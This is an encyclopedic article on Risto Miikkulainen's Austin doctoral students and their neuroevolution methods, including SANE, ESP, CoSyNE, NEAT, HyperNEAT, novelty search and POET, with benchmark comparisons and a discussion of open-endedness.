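# Risto Miikkulainen's doctoral students and their influence on neuroevolution

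## The Austin research group and the idea of evolving neural networks

Neuroevolution produces artificial neural networks by repeated variation and selection. A program makes many networks, scores each one on a task, discards the weak ones and builds new networks from altered copies of the strong ones. The computer scientist Risto Miikkulainen has led the Neural Networks Research Group at the University of Texas at Austin since 1990, and several of his doctoral students developed methods that became standard in this field. The best known is Kenneth Stanley. In 2002, he and Miikkulainen published NEAT, a method for evolving a network's structure along with its numerical settings. Former students went on to Uber, OpenAI, the IT services company Cognizant and Lila Sciences, a company that applies AI to scientific research. Their jobs alone don't show how much of the work at those places derives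 from research in Austin.

### Training a network and breeding one

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies the signal from each incoming connection by that connection's weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its output. The weights therefore determine what the network does, and training mostly means finding good ones.

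The usual method follows a gradient. The programmer defines an error L that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The computer then works out how L would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error: w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights and η is the step size. Backpropagation finds these slopes efficiently by working from the output back to the input. The method needs an error with a usable slope and, in its most common form, examples with known answers.

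Neuroevolution can work without either. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen (2025), works through one generation with 100 candidates. Each candidate is a genome, the encoded description from which the program builds a network. In this example, the genome is a list of all the network's weights. The program fills the first 100 genomes with random numbers, builds the networks and has each one attempt the task. A network's fitness is how well it does. The program keeps the best 20 genomes, deletes the other 80 and replaces them with offspring.

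To make an offspring, the program first combines two survivors by picking each weight at random from one or the other, which is called crossover. It then changes a weight at random, which is called mutation. Suppose the parents are (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and (0.1, 0.9, −0.4). Crossover might give (0.5, 0.9, −0.4), and mutation might then turn the 0.9 into 0.7. Crossover can combine the strengths of genomes that are already fairly good, while mutation supplies values that none of the survivors had. The 20 survivors and 80 offspring bring the population back to 100, and the cycle repeats until some network performs well enough.

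This loop doesn't require knowing what a network should have done at any particular moment. Miikkulainen's encyclopedia entry *Neuroevolution* gives this as the field's original motivation in the 1990s. In games, vehicle control and robotics, nobody knows the best action at each step, and people find out how well a series of actions worked only after it ends. If a network steers a simulated car and crashes after forty seconds, that time can serve as its fitness score, and no one has to work out which turn of the wheel was the mistake.

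Reinforcement learning, which also means learning to act from rewards, is another option for such tasks. Most of its methods improve a single network step by step. Risi and colleagues, who advocate the evolutionary approach, argue that this leaves reinforcement learning prone to getting stuck where every small change makes things worse, even though a much better solution exists further off, whereas a population can search several regions at once. In the same chapter, they credit reinforcement learning with a part in beating the best human players at chess and Go. The main argument for evolution in these tasks is therefore that it needs little information, but it requires a great many trials. Two hundred generations of 100 networks come to 20,000 attempts, more than most physical robots could withstand. Miikkulainen calls it a crucial limitation that developers usually have to evolve controllers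 in simulation, or against a learned model of the task, and then transfer them to the real machine.

The plain version, which evolves one long list of weights for a fixed network, also runs into trouble on harder problems. The population can fill up with near-copies of a mediocre solution before a better one appears. A large network has too many weights to search all at once. The third problem, called "competing conventions", is that two neurons in the middle of a network can swap places, along with their connections, and change the genome without changing how the network behaves. Ten such neurons allow 10!, or 3,628,800, orderings of the same network. If two good parents store their neurons in different orders, their child may get one neuron twice and miss another. Much of the Austin students' work went into getting around these three problems.

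### Forty dissertations

Before he turned to evolution, Miikkulainen took his doctorate at UCLA in 1990 under Michael Dyer, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Risto Miikkulainen*, with a dissertation on DISCERN, a neural network that processed simple stories. In spring 1991 the undergraduate Brad Fullmer wrote an honors thesis on evolving networks from a genetic encoding, according to Miikkulainen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). In 1995 the National Science Foundation gave the group about $250,000 for a project on "symbiotic evolution". David Moriarty's 1997 dissertation, which has the same title as the grant, was the third Miikkulainen supervised and the first about evolution. Stanley, who entered AI research in the late 1990s, recalled in an article for O'Reilly that neuroevolution was then "an unusual, even obscure field".

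By May 2026 the CV listed 40 dissertations. Two students earned their degrees abroad, Yaron Silberman at the Hebrew University in 2005 and Nora Aguirre Sampayo at the Monterrey Institute of Technology in Mexico in 2021. Twelve of the 40 titles contain some form of the word "evolution", but about 17 of the dissertations are on the subject, since some titles leave out the method. Aditya Rawal's title mentions only "gated recurrent" networks, a type of network with a memory, but he used evolution to find his designs. Garrett Bingham's title refers to "activation function discovery", for which he combined evolution with gradient descent.

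That count is approximate because some dissertations are hard to classify. Elliot Meyerson's, about modules that a network shares between tasks, could be counted either way, and Matthew Alden's is about evolutionary search but not especially about neural networks. On any reasonable count, though, more than half of the students worked on something else. Seven dissertations deal with vision and four with language or memory, including Uli Grasemann's on language in schizophrenia. The rest range from meditation to robot table tennis.

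The table covers the former students who matter most for what follows.

| Student | Dissertation | Year | First post | Latest documented post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Moriarty | Symbiotic Evolution of Neural Networks in Sequential Decision Tasks | 1997 | Apple | Apple |
| James Bednar | Self-Organization of Visual Function | 2002 | Postdoc, Austin | University of Edinburgh (2015) |
| Faustino Gomez | Robust Nonlinear Control with Neuroevolution | 2003 | Postdoc, Austin | Postdoc at the research institute IDSIA, Switzerland |
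| Kenneth Stanley | Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification | 2004 | Postdoc, Austin | Senior Vice President of Open-Endedness, Lila Sciences |
| Jacob Schrum | Evolving Multimodal Behavior Through Modular Multiobjective Neuroevolution | 2014 | Assistant professor, Southwestern University | Southwestern University (2015) |
| Aditya Rawal | Discovering Gated Recurrent Neural Network Architectures | 2018 | Uber AI Labs | Uber AI Labs |
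| Jason Liang | Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search for Deep Learning | 2018 | Sentient Technologies | Cognizant (2020) |
| Elliot Meyerson | Discovering Multi-Purpose Modules Through Deep Multitask Learning | 2018 | Sentient Technologies | Cognizant AI Lab (2025) |

The CV mostly lists early positions, so several of these people have probably moved since. Each year in the last column is the latest in which a source lists the person there.

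After a year as a postdoc in Austin, Stanley joined the University of Central Florida, where he became a professor and ran a research group. In 2015 he co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a startup that Uber bought at the end of 2016 and turned into Uber AI Labs. In 2020 he left for OpenAI to lead a team on open-endedness, the study of processes that keep producing new and interesting results without a final goal. He then co-founded Maven, a social network, and stepped down in August 2024. He leads work on open-ended discovery at Lila Sciences, according to the company's staff page *Kenneth Stanley, PhD*.

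Liang and Meyerson took a different route, because their adviser went with them. Miikkulainen was a fellow at the AI company Sentient Technologies from 2015, its vice president of research in 2017 and its chief technology officer in 2018, the year he moved to Cognizant. By 2020 both former students were on Cognizant's evolutionary AI team, according to the news page of the Neural Networks Research Group (NNRG). Their careers are therefore weak evidence that students spread the group's ideas, and are better described as part of the group moving into a company.

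### James Bednar and the visual cortex

Bednar belongs to the group's other long-running line of work, on how the visual cortex wires itself. It began with Joseph Sirosh's 1995 dissertation and continued with Yoonsuck Choe's in 2001. Their models are self-organizing, meaning that they learn without a score or a right answer. Neurons that are active together strengthen their connections, and over many input patterns neighbouring neurons come to respond to similar features, such as edges at a similar angle.

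Bednar wanted to know how newborns can respond to the orientation of edges and turn towards faces before they have had much to learn from. A genome would have to be enormous to specify the necessary wiring connection by connection. But nervous systems are active before birth, even without light, and Bednar's dissertation, *Learning to see*, builds on this. He proposed that genes may specify *training patterns*, which the developing brain generates and then learns from with the same general-purpose mechanisms it later uses to learn from the outside world. His simulations learned first from internal patterns and then from images. The first phase was enough to produce the newborn's orientation processing and face detection, and the second extended both. The simulations show that this scheme could work, but biologists would have to establish whether infants' brains rely on it.

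The software for such models became Topographica, a general simulator of the maps that cortical neurons form. Bednar, Choe and Miikkulainen demonstrated it to neuroscientists in November 2002, and it accompanied *Computational Maps in the Visual Cortex*, the book they published with Sirosh in 2005. Bednar took the research to Edinburgh, where he co-supervised Judah De Paula's Austin dissertation on color vision. He was still teaching the subject at Edinburgh in 2015, according to his slides, *Early Vision and Visual System Development*.

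This branch overlapped with neuroevolution in *Constructing good learners using evolved pattern generators* (2005), in which Vinod Valsalam, then a doctoral student in the group, Bednar and Miikkulainen tested whether an artificial learner could benefit from the same kind of prenatal training. The genome describes a pattern generator and contains no network weights. A network trains first on the generator's patterns and then on the real data, and selection favors generators whose networks learn well. Evolution thus supplies a bias that learning refines. On handwritten digits, the early training improved the result, and the search took far fewer generations than evolving the weights directly because a generator has fewer parameters to set. The paper won a best-paper award at GECCO, the main conference on evolutionary computation, and the three followed it with a journal article, *Developing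 Complex Systems Using Evolved Pattern Generators* (2007).

### Students, associates and three ways for an idea to spread

Several people who often appear beside these names were never Miikkulainen's doctoral students. Joel Lehman took his doctorate under Stanley in Florida, then came to Austin as a postdoctoral researcher from 2012 to 2014. His doctoral work belongs to Stanley's laboratory and is connected to Austin only because Stanley trained there. Jeff Clune has no such tie; he wrote his dissertation at Michigan State University under Charles Ofria and later worked at both Uber and OpenAI. Clune, Lehman, Stanley and Miikkulainen published a joint review of neuroevolution in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, but this collaboration doesn't make them one school. Xin Qiu and Babak Hodjat, regular co-authors at Cognizant, are also not among the 40.

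Ideas from Austin can spread through former students who join other laboratories, or through published methods that strangers pick up. Stanley's move to Uber proves little about a former student's influence unless people there then did work recognizably continuous with his earlier research. In 2015 the gamer Seth Bling used NEAT, a published method, to evolve a player for a Mario game, and his video had over two million views by the time NNRG reported it. His debt to Austin is clear because he used the method by name, though no former student had to be involved.

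Independent work on the same idea is what is most easily mistaken for influence. Researchers were already evolving the structure of networks before 2002. In his encyclopedia entry, Miikkulainen cites Peter Angeline, Gregory Saunders and Jordan Pollack, who published an algorithm in 1994 that constructed recurrent networks by evolution. He also lists Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong alongside Moriarty and Gomez among those who evolved parts of solutions instead of whole ones. A company that evolves network structures today may have started from NEAT, from that older work or from neither, and the only way to find out is to compare the algorithms and check whom its researchers cite.

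## How the students' methods evolve weights and structure

Basic neuroevolution copies and alters whole networks, so a good neuron is lost when the rest of its network performs badly. David Moriarty's SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution) evolves individual neurons instead.

### Evolving neurons and single weights

SANE keeps a population of neurons, each with its own connections and weights. A second population consists of blueprints, which are lists of neurons to combine. The program builds a network from each blueprint, runs it on the task and gives the network's score to its neurons. A population of near-copies does badly because a good network needs neurons that do different things, and this helps prevent the loss of variety that stalls ordinary populations. Moriarty and Miikkulainen reported in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution* that SANE learned to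 balance one pole on a cart 9 to 16 times faster than the Adaptive Heuristic Critic and twice as fast as Q-learning, both early reinforcement learning methods.

In SANE any neuron can mate with any other, even if the two do different jobs. Faustino Gomez's ESP (Enforced SubPopulations) gives each position in the network a separate subpopulation and builds each network from one neuron of each. Neurons mate only within their subpopulation, so crossover combines candidates for the same position, which avoids the competing conventions problem. The subpopulations start out alike and then specialize. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, a later chapter of the textbook by Risi and colleagues, describes a simulated robot running through a maze. One subpopulation produced neurons that slowed the robot before an obstacle, and others produced neurons that steered it left or right. Most subpopulations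 covered at least two of these jobs to some extent, so one poor neuron didn't ruin the network.

In his dissertation, *Robust non-linear control through neuroevolution*, Gomez sought controllers for real machines and judged that neuroevolution had not yet succeeded on full-scale nonlinear control problems. He continued this work at IDSIA in Switzerland. There, Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008) divided the network further, down to individual weights, in *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*.

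Their method, CoSyNE, keeps a separate subpopulation of candidate weights for each connection. For a network with six connections and 30 candidates for each, the program arranges the weights in a table with six rows and 30 columns, where each column is one complete network. It tests all 30 networks, breeds the best quarter and overwrites the worst weights with the offspring. Then it shuffles the older weights within each row, so that each belongs to a different network in the next generation. This gives a useful weight in a bad network more chances, and the population converges more slowly. The shuffling also breaks up good combinations, which Gomez and his co-authors warned could become a problem in large networks.

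### How NEAT grows a network

SANE, ESP and CoSyNE all evolve components for a network whose layout the programmer has chosen. Kenneth Stanley's NEAT also evolves the layout. This makes crossover difficult, because networks with different shapes have genomes of different lengths, and the fourth gene in one may describe a connection that the other lacks. This is a harder form of the competing conventions problem. Some earlier researchers, including Angeline and colleagues, gave up crossover for this reason.

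In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), Stanley and Miikkulainen proposed a solution that records where each gene came from. A NEAT gene describes one connection: the neuron it starts from, the neuron it leads to, its weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number. Whenever a mutation creates a new connection, the program gives it the next unused number, which offspring inherit unchanged. If the same connection arises twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. Two genes with the same number therefore have the same origin and describe the same connection, even if their weights now differ.

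Two kinds of mutation enlarge a network. One adds a connection between two unconnected neurons. The other inserts a new neuron into an existing connection. The program switches off the old connection's gene and adds two genes that connect the new neuron in its place. The incoming connection gets a weight of 1 and the outgoing one gets the old weight, so the network behaves almost as before.

For crossover, the program lines up the parents' genes by innovation number. When both parents have a gene, the child gets either version at random. If one parent is fitter, the child inherits unmatched genes only from that parent, so it has exactly that parent's set of connections, with some weights from the other. If the parents are equally fit, the program picks the unmatched genes at random too, so the child can have a new mixture of their structures.

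New structure usually lowers a network's score at first, since its weights haven't had time to adjust. Left to compete with everyone, the altered network would die out within a generation or so. NEAT therefore groups similar genomes into species and makes them compete mainly with each other. The similarity measure is the compatibility distance:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

D is the number of disjoint genes, which are unmatched genes within the other genome's range of innovation numbers. E is the number of excess genes, which are those beyond that range. W is the average weight difference between matching genes, and N is the number of genes in the larger genome, though the program may set N to 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen used c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.4, and put two genomes in different species if δ exceeded 3.

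In a hypothetical example, two small genomes share an ancestor with genes 1, 2 and 3. In genome A, a mutation has split connection 2 and added genes 4 and 5. In genome B, a mutation has split connection 1 and added genes 6 and 7.

| Gene | Weight in A | Weight in B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 (off) | Matching, difference 0.4 |
| 2 | −1.2 (off) | −0.2 | Matching, difference 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Matching, difference 0.4 |
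| 4, 5 | 1.0, −1.2 | none | Disjoint |
| 6, 7 | none | 1.0, 0.9 | Excess |

The average weight difference is (0.4 + 1.0 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6. With N = 1, δ = 2 + 2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 4.24, so A and B belong to different species. Dividing by N = 5 would give 1.04 and put them in the same species. A network that has just split one connection differs from its parent by two genes, which isn't enough to cross the threshold unless the weights also differ a lot. Protection therefore tends to begin after a few changes have accumulated. In a typical run that Stanley and Miikkulainen plotted, the whole population was one species until about the fifth generation.

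Species only help if the largest one doesn't take all the places in the next generation, so NEAT divides each network's fitness by the size of its species before allocating offspring. If one species has 50 members with an average fitness of 10 and another has five with an average of 8, they split the offspring 10 to 8. The small species therefore gets 44 percent of the places with 9 percent of the members.

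Evolution starts from networks whose inputs connect directly to the outputs, with no neurons in between. Most earlier methods started from random structures containing many untested neurons and connections, and their scoring did not reward removing them. Starting with minimal networks leaves fewer weights to search, and additions last only if they prove useful. This approach depends on dividing the population into species, because otherwise the first additions would disappear.

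### Two poles on a cart

The main test was to balance two hinged poles, one a meter long and the other ten centimeters, on a simulated cart on a 4.8-meter track. Every 0.02 seconds, the network chose a force to push the cart left or right. It succeeded if it kept both poles up for 100,000 steps, about half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version, the network received the cart's position, the angles of the poles and all their velocities. The harder version left out the velocities, so the network needed loops in its connections to keep track of movement.

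On the easier version, NEAT needed to try an average of 3,600 networks and ESP 3,800, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. NEAT's networks were smaller, with at most four hidden neurons (those between input and output), compared with ten for ESP. On the harder version, NEAT needed to try 33,184 networks, ESP 169,466 and Cellular Encoding 840,000. Cellular Encoding, by Frédéric Gruau and colleagues, evolves programs that build a network by cell division.

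The claim that NEAT was five times faster than ESP and 25 times faster than Cellular Encoding needs qualification. ESP got stuck and restarted about four times per solution, while NEAT never had to restart. Stanley and Miikkulainen found that the two methods ran at similar speeds when restarts were excluded, so NEAT's advantage over ESP was reliability. For Cellular Encoding, they list an average of 840,000 evaluations over 20 simulations, but according to Gomez and colleagues, Gruau's team had reported a single run.

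Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT one at a time, using the easier version of the task.

| Version of NEAT | Evaluations in successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,600 | 0 |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0 |
| Random starting structures | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting structures, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed structure with ten hidden neurons | 30,239 | 80% |

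They concluded that every component is necessary. The results support the minimal start most clearly. The version without species also had to start from random structures, because its networks could not have grown otherwise, so it should be compared with the row above. In that comparison, removing species reduces speed only slightly but raises the number of failures from one to five out of 20 runs. The last row averages just four successful runs. It shows that a fixed structure did poorly when combined with the rest of NEAT, but not that fixed structures are a handicap in general, because ESP used one and did about as well as complete NEAT.

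Later methods outperformed both. The following table gives the average number of evaluations. Results for the harder version use Gruau's scoring rule, which penalizes a network for shaking the cart to keep the poles up.

| Method | Velocities given, Gomez and colleagues | Velocities hidden, Stanley and Miikkulainen | Velocities hidden, Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 474,329 | – | 1,232,296 |
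| Plain neuroevolution | 22,100 | – | 87,623 |
| SANE | 12,600 | – | 451,612 |
| ESP | 3,800 | 169,466 | 26,342 |
| NEAT | 3,600 | 33,184 | 6,929 |
| CMA-ES | 895 | – | 6,061 |
| CoSyNE | 954 | – | 3,416 |

CMA-ES, which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed outside the Austin group, is an evolution strategy that learns which weights to change together. It did slightly better than CoSyNE on the easier version and worse on the harder one. Because CMA-ES also solved the harder version, the textbook chapter's claim that only CoSyNE could is wrong, though CoSyNE was the fastest.

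The last two columns measure slightly different things. In 2002 the long pole started one degree from vertical, and a successful network also had to cope with at least 200 of 625 other starting positions. In 2008 the pole started at four degrees, and Gomez and colleagues describe only the 100,000-step test. Their newer figure for NEAT comes from Stanley's *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification* (2004), which used populations of 16 networks instead of 1,000. Settings like these changed the results as much as the choice of algorithm did. With a simpler scoring rule, ESP's average on the harder version fell from 26,342 to 7,374.

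The one-pole task on which SANE had looked so fast is nearly worthless as a test. In the 2008 comparison, random guessing solved it in 199 attempts, while SANE took 302 and NEAT took 743. Gomez and colleagues hoped to "help put an end to the use of this task". Balancing two poles is a real test, since guessing takes hundreds of thousands of attempts, but CoSyNE solved it with a single hidden neuron. The benchmark can show which methods search a small space of weights efficiently and how they cope with missing information. It provides very little evidence about networks with thousands of neurons, or about today's reinforcement learning, which is much stronger than the 2008 methods that made no progress on the harder version in 12 hours.

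Better evidence that growth itself matters comes from a contest between robots, where no fixed level of skill counts as a solution. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, Stanley and Miikkulainen made simulated robots gather food for energy and then try to collide with an opponent that had less. They ran full NEAT 13 times and a version without growth 20 times, for 500 generations each. The growing networks developed significantly more sophisticated and successful strategies. Stanley and Miikkulainen argue that a growing network can add new skills to those it has, while a network of fixed size has to overwrite an old skill to learn a new one.

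### Several behaviors in one network

Neural networks represent gradual changes in behavior well, but evolution has trouble producing the abrupt switches that Ms. Pac-Man requires. The player eats pills while fleeing ghosts, but should chase the ghosts during the short time that a power pill makes them edible.

Jacob Schrum's dissertation extended NEAT to such problems with networks that have several output modules. Each module has its own outputs for choosing a move, plus a preference neuron. At every step, the module with the most active preference neuron chooses the move. Evolution shapes both what the modules do and when they are used, and in some versions a mutation can add another module. Selection uses separate scores for pills and ghosts, so networks that excel at only one of them can survive alongside each other, and the programmer doesn't have to decide how many pills a ghost is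 worth.

Schrum compared these networks with ordinary single-module networks and with networks whose division he had fixed himself, with one module for dangerous ghosts and another for edible ones. The networks that evolved their own division outscored both. Some of the best used one module only for escaping when surrounded, after luring the ghosts close to a power pill. This division differs from the obvious one between dangerous and edible ghosts, which explains how a human-designed split could do worse. The result depends on the game having distinct situations, and extra modules would add little in a task that requires one smooth behavior.

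### NEAT in other hands

Stanley and Miikkulainen themselves made NERO, a 2005 video game often given as the first example of NEAT in use, with colleagues and student volunteers in Austin. The player trains a squad of simulated soldiers by setting rewards for behavior such as approaching the enemy or avoiding fire, then sends them into battle against another squad. Ordinary NEAT replaces a whole generation at once, which would look odd on screen. The version in NERO replaces one weak soldier at a time, so the squad improves while the player watches.

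In 2017, the International Society for Artificial Life named the original NEAT article the outstanding paper of the decade from 2002 to 2012. Other programmers have written their own versions of NEAT. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *Tensorized NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies for GPU Acceleration* that the most popular version, NEAT-Python, has been the basis of many academic projects.

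Wang's group, at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to run NEAT on graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast when they apply the same operation to many equally sized blocks of numbers. NEAT's networks differ in size, so the group's library, TensorNEAT, pads each one with empty entries up to a set maximum. The whole population then fits into two large arrays, and the GPU can process all the networks at once. On simulated robot control tasks, TensorNEAT ran up to 500 times faster than NEAT-Python, though it doesn't reduce the number of trials the algorithm needs. It also makes a person choose the maximum number of neurons in advance, a requirement that Stanley and Miikkulainen had criticized in an earlier method and tried to avoid in NEAT.

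### Networks too large to list

A basic objection to NEAT, even with faster hardware, is that it uses a direct encoding, with one gene for every connection. Fully connecting two layers of 1,000 neurons takes a million genes, which NEAT adds one or two at a time. A mutation also can't change a repeated pattern everywhere at once. If a network needs the same edge detector at a hundred places in an image, the detector has to evolve separately at each one.

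An indirect encoding stores a rule for building the network. Stanley and Miikkulainen considered this in 2002 but decided against it because such rules can bias the search in ways that are hard to predict. At the University of Central Florida, Stanley returned to the idea with compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. A CPPN is a small network whose neurons apply different functions, such as a sine wave for repetition or a bell curve for symmetry. It takes the coordinates of a point and outputs a value, and the values over many points form a pattern. Visitors to the website Picbreeder used CPPNs to breed pictures.

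HyperNEAT, which Stanley published with David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci in 2009, uses the pattern to wire a large neural network. The programmer gives every neuron a position. For each pair of neurons, the CPPN takes their positions (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) and outputs the weight of the connection between them. If its output depends only on the differences x₂ − x₁ and y₂ − y₁, every neuron gets the same local wiring. NEAT evolves the CPPN, whose genome stays small however large the final network is. On a visual task, HyperNEAT produced working networks with more than eight million connections.

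The bias that had worried Stanley in 2002 persisted in HyperNEAT. In 2011, he, Jeff Clune and two others found that HyperNEAT's advantage over direct encodings grew with the regularity of the problem, and that it handled exceptions to a pattern poorly.

At IDSIA, Gomez developed a different indirect encoding with Jan Koutník, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others, which treats a network's table of weights like an image to compress. The genome holds a small set of coefficients, each setting the strength of one wave pattern, and adding up the waves gives all the weights. In 2013 they used it to evolve networks with over a million weights that drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS from video images. The method works best when neighboring weights are similar, since sharp differences need many more coefficients. Researchers at Uber later showed that direct encoding can also work at this scale, evolving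 networks with millions of weights by mutating the weights themselves.

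## Searching without a fixed goal

Almost every method described so far breeds from the networks that do best at a task. Stanley came to doubt this rule because of Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures drawn by CPPNs. He once chose a picture that looked like an alien face, and several generations later it turned into a racecar, according to Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026). Someone trying to breed a car would have had no reason to keep the face.

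Stanley and Joel Lehman made the general case in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. It comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The steps that lead to an ambitious result often don't resemble it.
2. A score that rewards resemblance to the result therefore rejects those steps.
3. So a search should sometimes ignore its goal.

### Testing the premises

Picbreeder's records support the first premise. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents of the next 15, and could publish a result for others to continue from. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traced one published picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Such family trees show that an indirect route worked, but not that a direct one would have failed.

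Researchers have tested the second premise by taking a finished Picbreeder picture as the goal. Earle and colleagues note in their review of this work that evolution fails to find the picture again when it selects only for similarity to it, even though the picture is known to be reachable. Gradient descent on a network with a fixed layout reproduces the picture well, but the layout matters. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found that gradient descent failed on the irregular networks NEAT had grown and worked only after they rearranged the neurons into regular layers. So whether a goal misleads a search depends partly on the search method. Gradient descent also had a finished picture to copy, whereas an inventor has no finished invention to copy.

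Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, defend a stronger version of the premise. They argue that people may be unable to recognize the value of a new concept, such as entropy or the gene, because the problems that would justify it can't yet be stated. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, offers some contrary evidence. He used features available as soon as a theorem is proved, such as the length of its proof, to predict which theorems mathematicians would single out. His model ranked a chosen theorem above an unchosen one in 78 to 83 percent of pairs, and adding data on how often later proofs used the theorem did not improve its predictions. Mathematicians' interest is therefore fairly predictable, at least for theorems stated in existing concepts, but Cao and Yang's claim is about new concepts, which are harder to test.

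Even if both premises hold, the conclusion must still be limited to "sometimes". When the score rises steadily on the way to a goal, ignoring it wastes trials. When a single score is misleading, a search can also pursue many goals at once.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's first answer was to drop the goal altogether. Novelty search scores a candidate only by how far its behavior lies from behavior the search has already seen:

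ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behavior, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbor among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates, and dist is a distance the programmer defines. If k is 3 and the nearest neighbors are 2, 3 and 7 units away, the candidate's novelty is 4.

In their 2011 article *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The conventional method rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, while novelty search rewarded them for stopping where few others had. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot that got stuck in one scored well on distance, and its descendants had to score worse before they could score better. Under novelty search, a dead end was no longer rewarded once many robots had reached it. Novelty search solved this maze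 in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for selection by distance and 4 of 40 for random selection.

Novelty search still requires somebody to choose the behavior measure. Measuring where a robot stops suits a maze, where the task is to reach a certain place, so that choice uses some knowledge of the goal. If the programmer had measured wheel movements instead, the search could have kept collecting new ways to jitter forever. Even with a good measure, a large space contains endless useless novelty. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the maze, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search lost its advantage.

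Quality-diversity methods are the main response. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune published in 2015, divides the possible behaviors into cells and keeps the best candidate found for each. It alters one of these candidates, finds the offspring's cell, and keeps the offspring if that cell is empty or holds a worse candidate. Thomas Sheppard, a researcher at Lila, compares this to listing the best restaurant at each price in each neighborhood, whereas ordinary optimization would name one restaurant for the whole city. A useless novelty survives only until a better candidate lands in its cell. Offspring can also land in a different cell from their parents, so progress on one problem can lead to progress on another. In the Innovation Engine, a related program by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune, good pictures of one category often descended from pictures of unrelated categories.

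Someone still has to choose the cells and define "best". Gangloff's results suggest that a program could learn part of this judgment from people's past choices. That would make the measure less arbitrary but tie the search to people's existing tastes.

### POET invents its own problems

Novelty search and MAP-Elites explore solutions to a fixed problem, so they can run out of things to find. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes an algorithm that changes the problems too. Wang, Lehman and colleagues developed it at Uber, with Stanley and Clune as senior authors.

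POET keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a neural network that makes a simulated two-legged walker cross it. The first course is flat. From then on, the program repeats three operations:

- It alters existing courses to make new ones, with wider gaps, higher stumps, steeper stairs or rougher ground. A course can produce offspring only once its own walker scores at least 200. The program tries an existing network on each new course and keeps the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy.
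- It trains each network on its own course with an evolution strategy, which tries many random changes to the weights and moves towards those that scored well.
- It tries networks from other pairs on each course. If one of them does better than the present network, it takes over.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the walkers needed to train on other courses first. They took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained networks on them from scratch with the same evolution strategy, five times per course. A score of 230 counted as success. The best of the five runs reached 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling lost them 100 points.

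A second control trained a network on gradually harder versions of the target course. This also failed on many of the courses, and Wang and colleagues found that transfers between pairs were essential to POET's success. The controls are good evidence that an indirect search can solve courses that a direct search can't. However, they favor POET in one way, because every test course was one it had already solved. Someone who needs a walker for a particular course can't assume that POET will ever produce one.

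Miikkulainen's former student Aditya Rawal joined Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley in writing the sequel, *Enhanced POET* (2020). *Enhanced POET* identifies two weaknesses in the first study: its limited world of obstacle courses and its lack of a general way to measure open-ended progress.

### What counts as open-ended

In 2026 Stanley defined open-endedness as a divergent search that "continues to produce interesting discoveries indefinitely", and ideally more interesting ones the longer it runs. The definition depends mainly on what counts as interesting, which he leaves to human judgment.

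Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, replace it with prediction. An observer watches a system produce one item after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting item T after seeing the items up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
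- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes prediction better.

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the static and nothing harder to predict follows. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary channels, it fails the second condition, because past channels don't help predict the next.

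Picbreeder fits both definitions fairly well. Its pictures branched in many directions, and people kept finding ones they thought worth publishing, as Stanley requires. Hughes and colleagues require an observer outside the system, which here means someone who looks through the archive without breeding anything. That person could hardly foresee the car from the early blobs, but would predict a picture better after seeing its parent. The difficulty is the word "indefinitely", because the site closed around 2016, with 9,758 published pictures in the surviving data, and nobody can know whether people would have kept finding new pictures worth publishing. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by calling a system finitely open-ended over a stated period.

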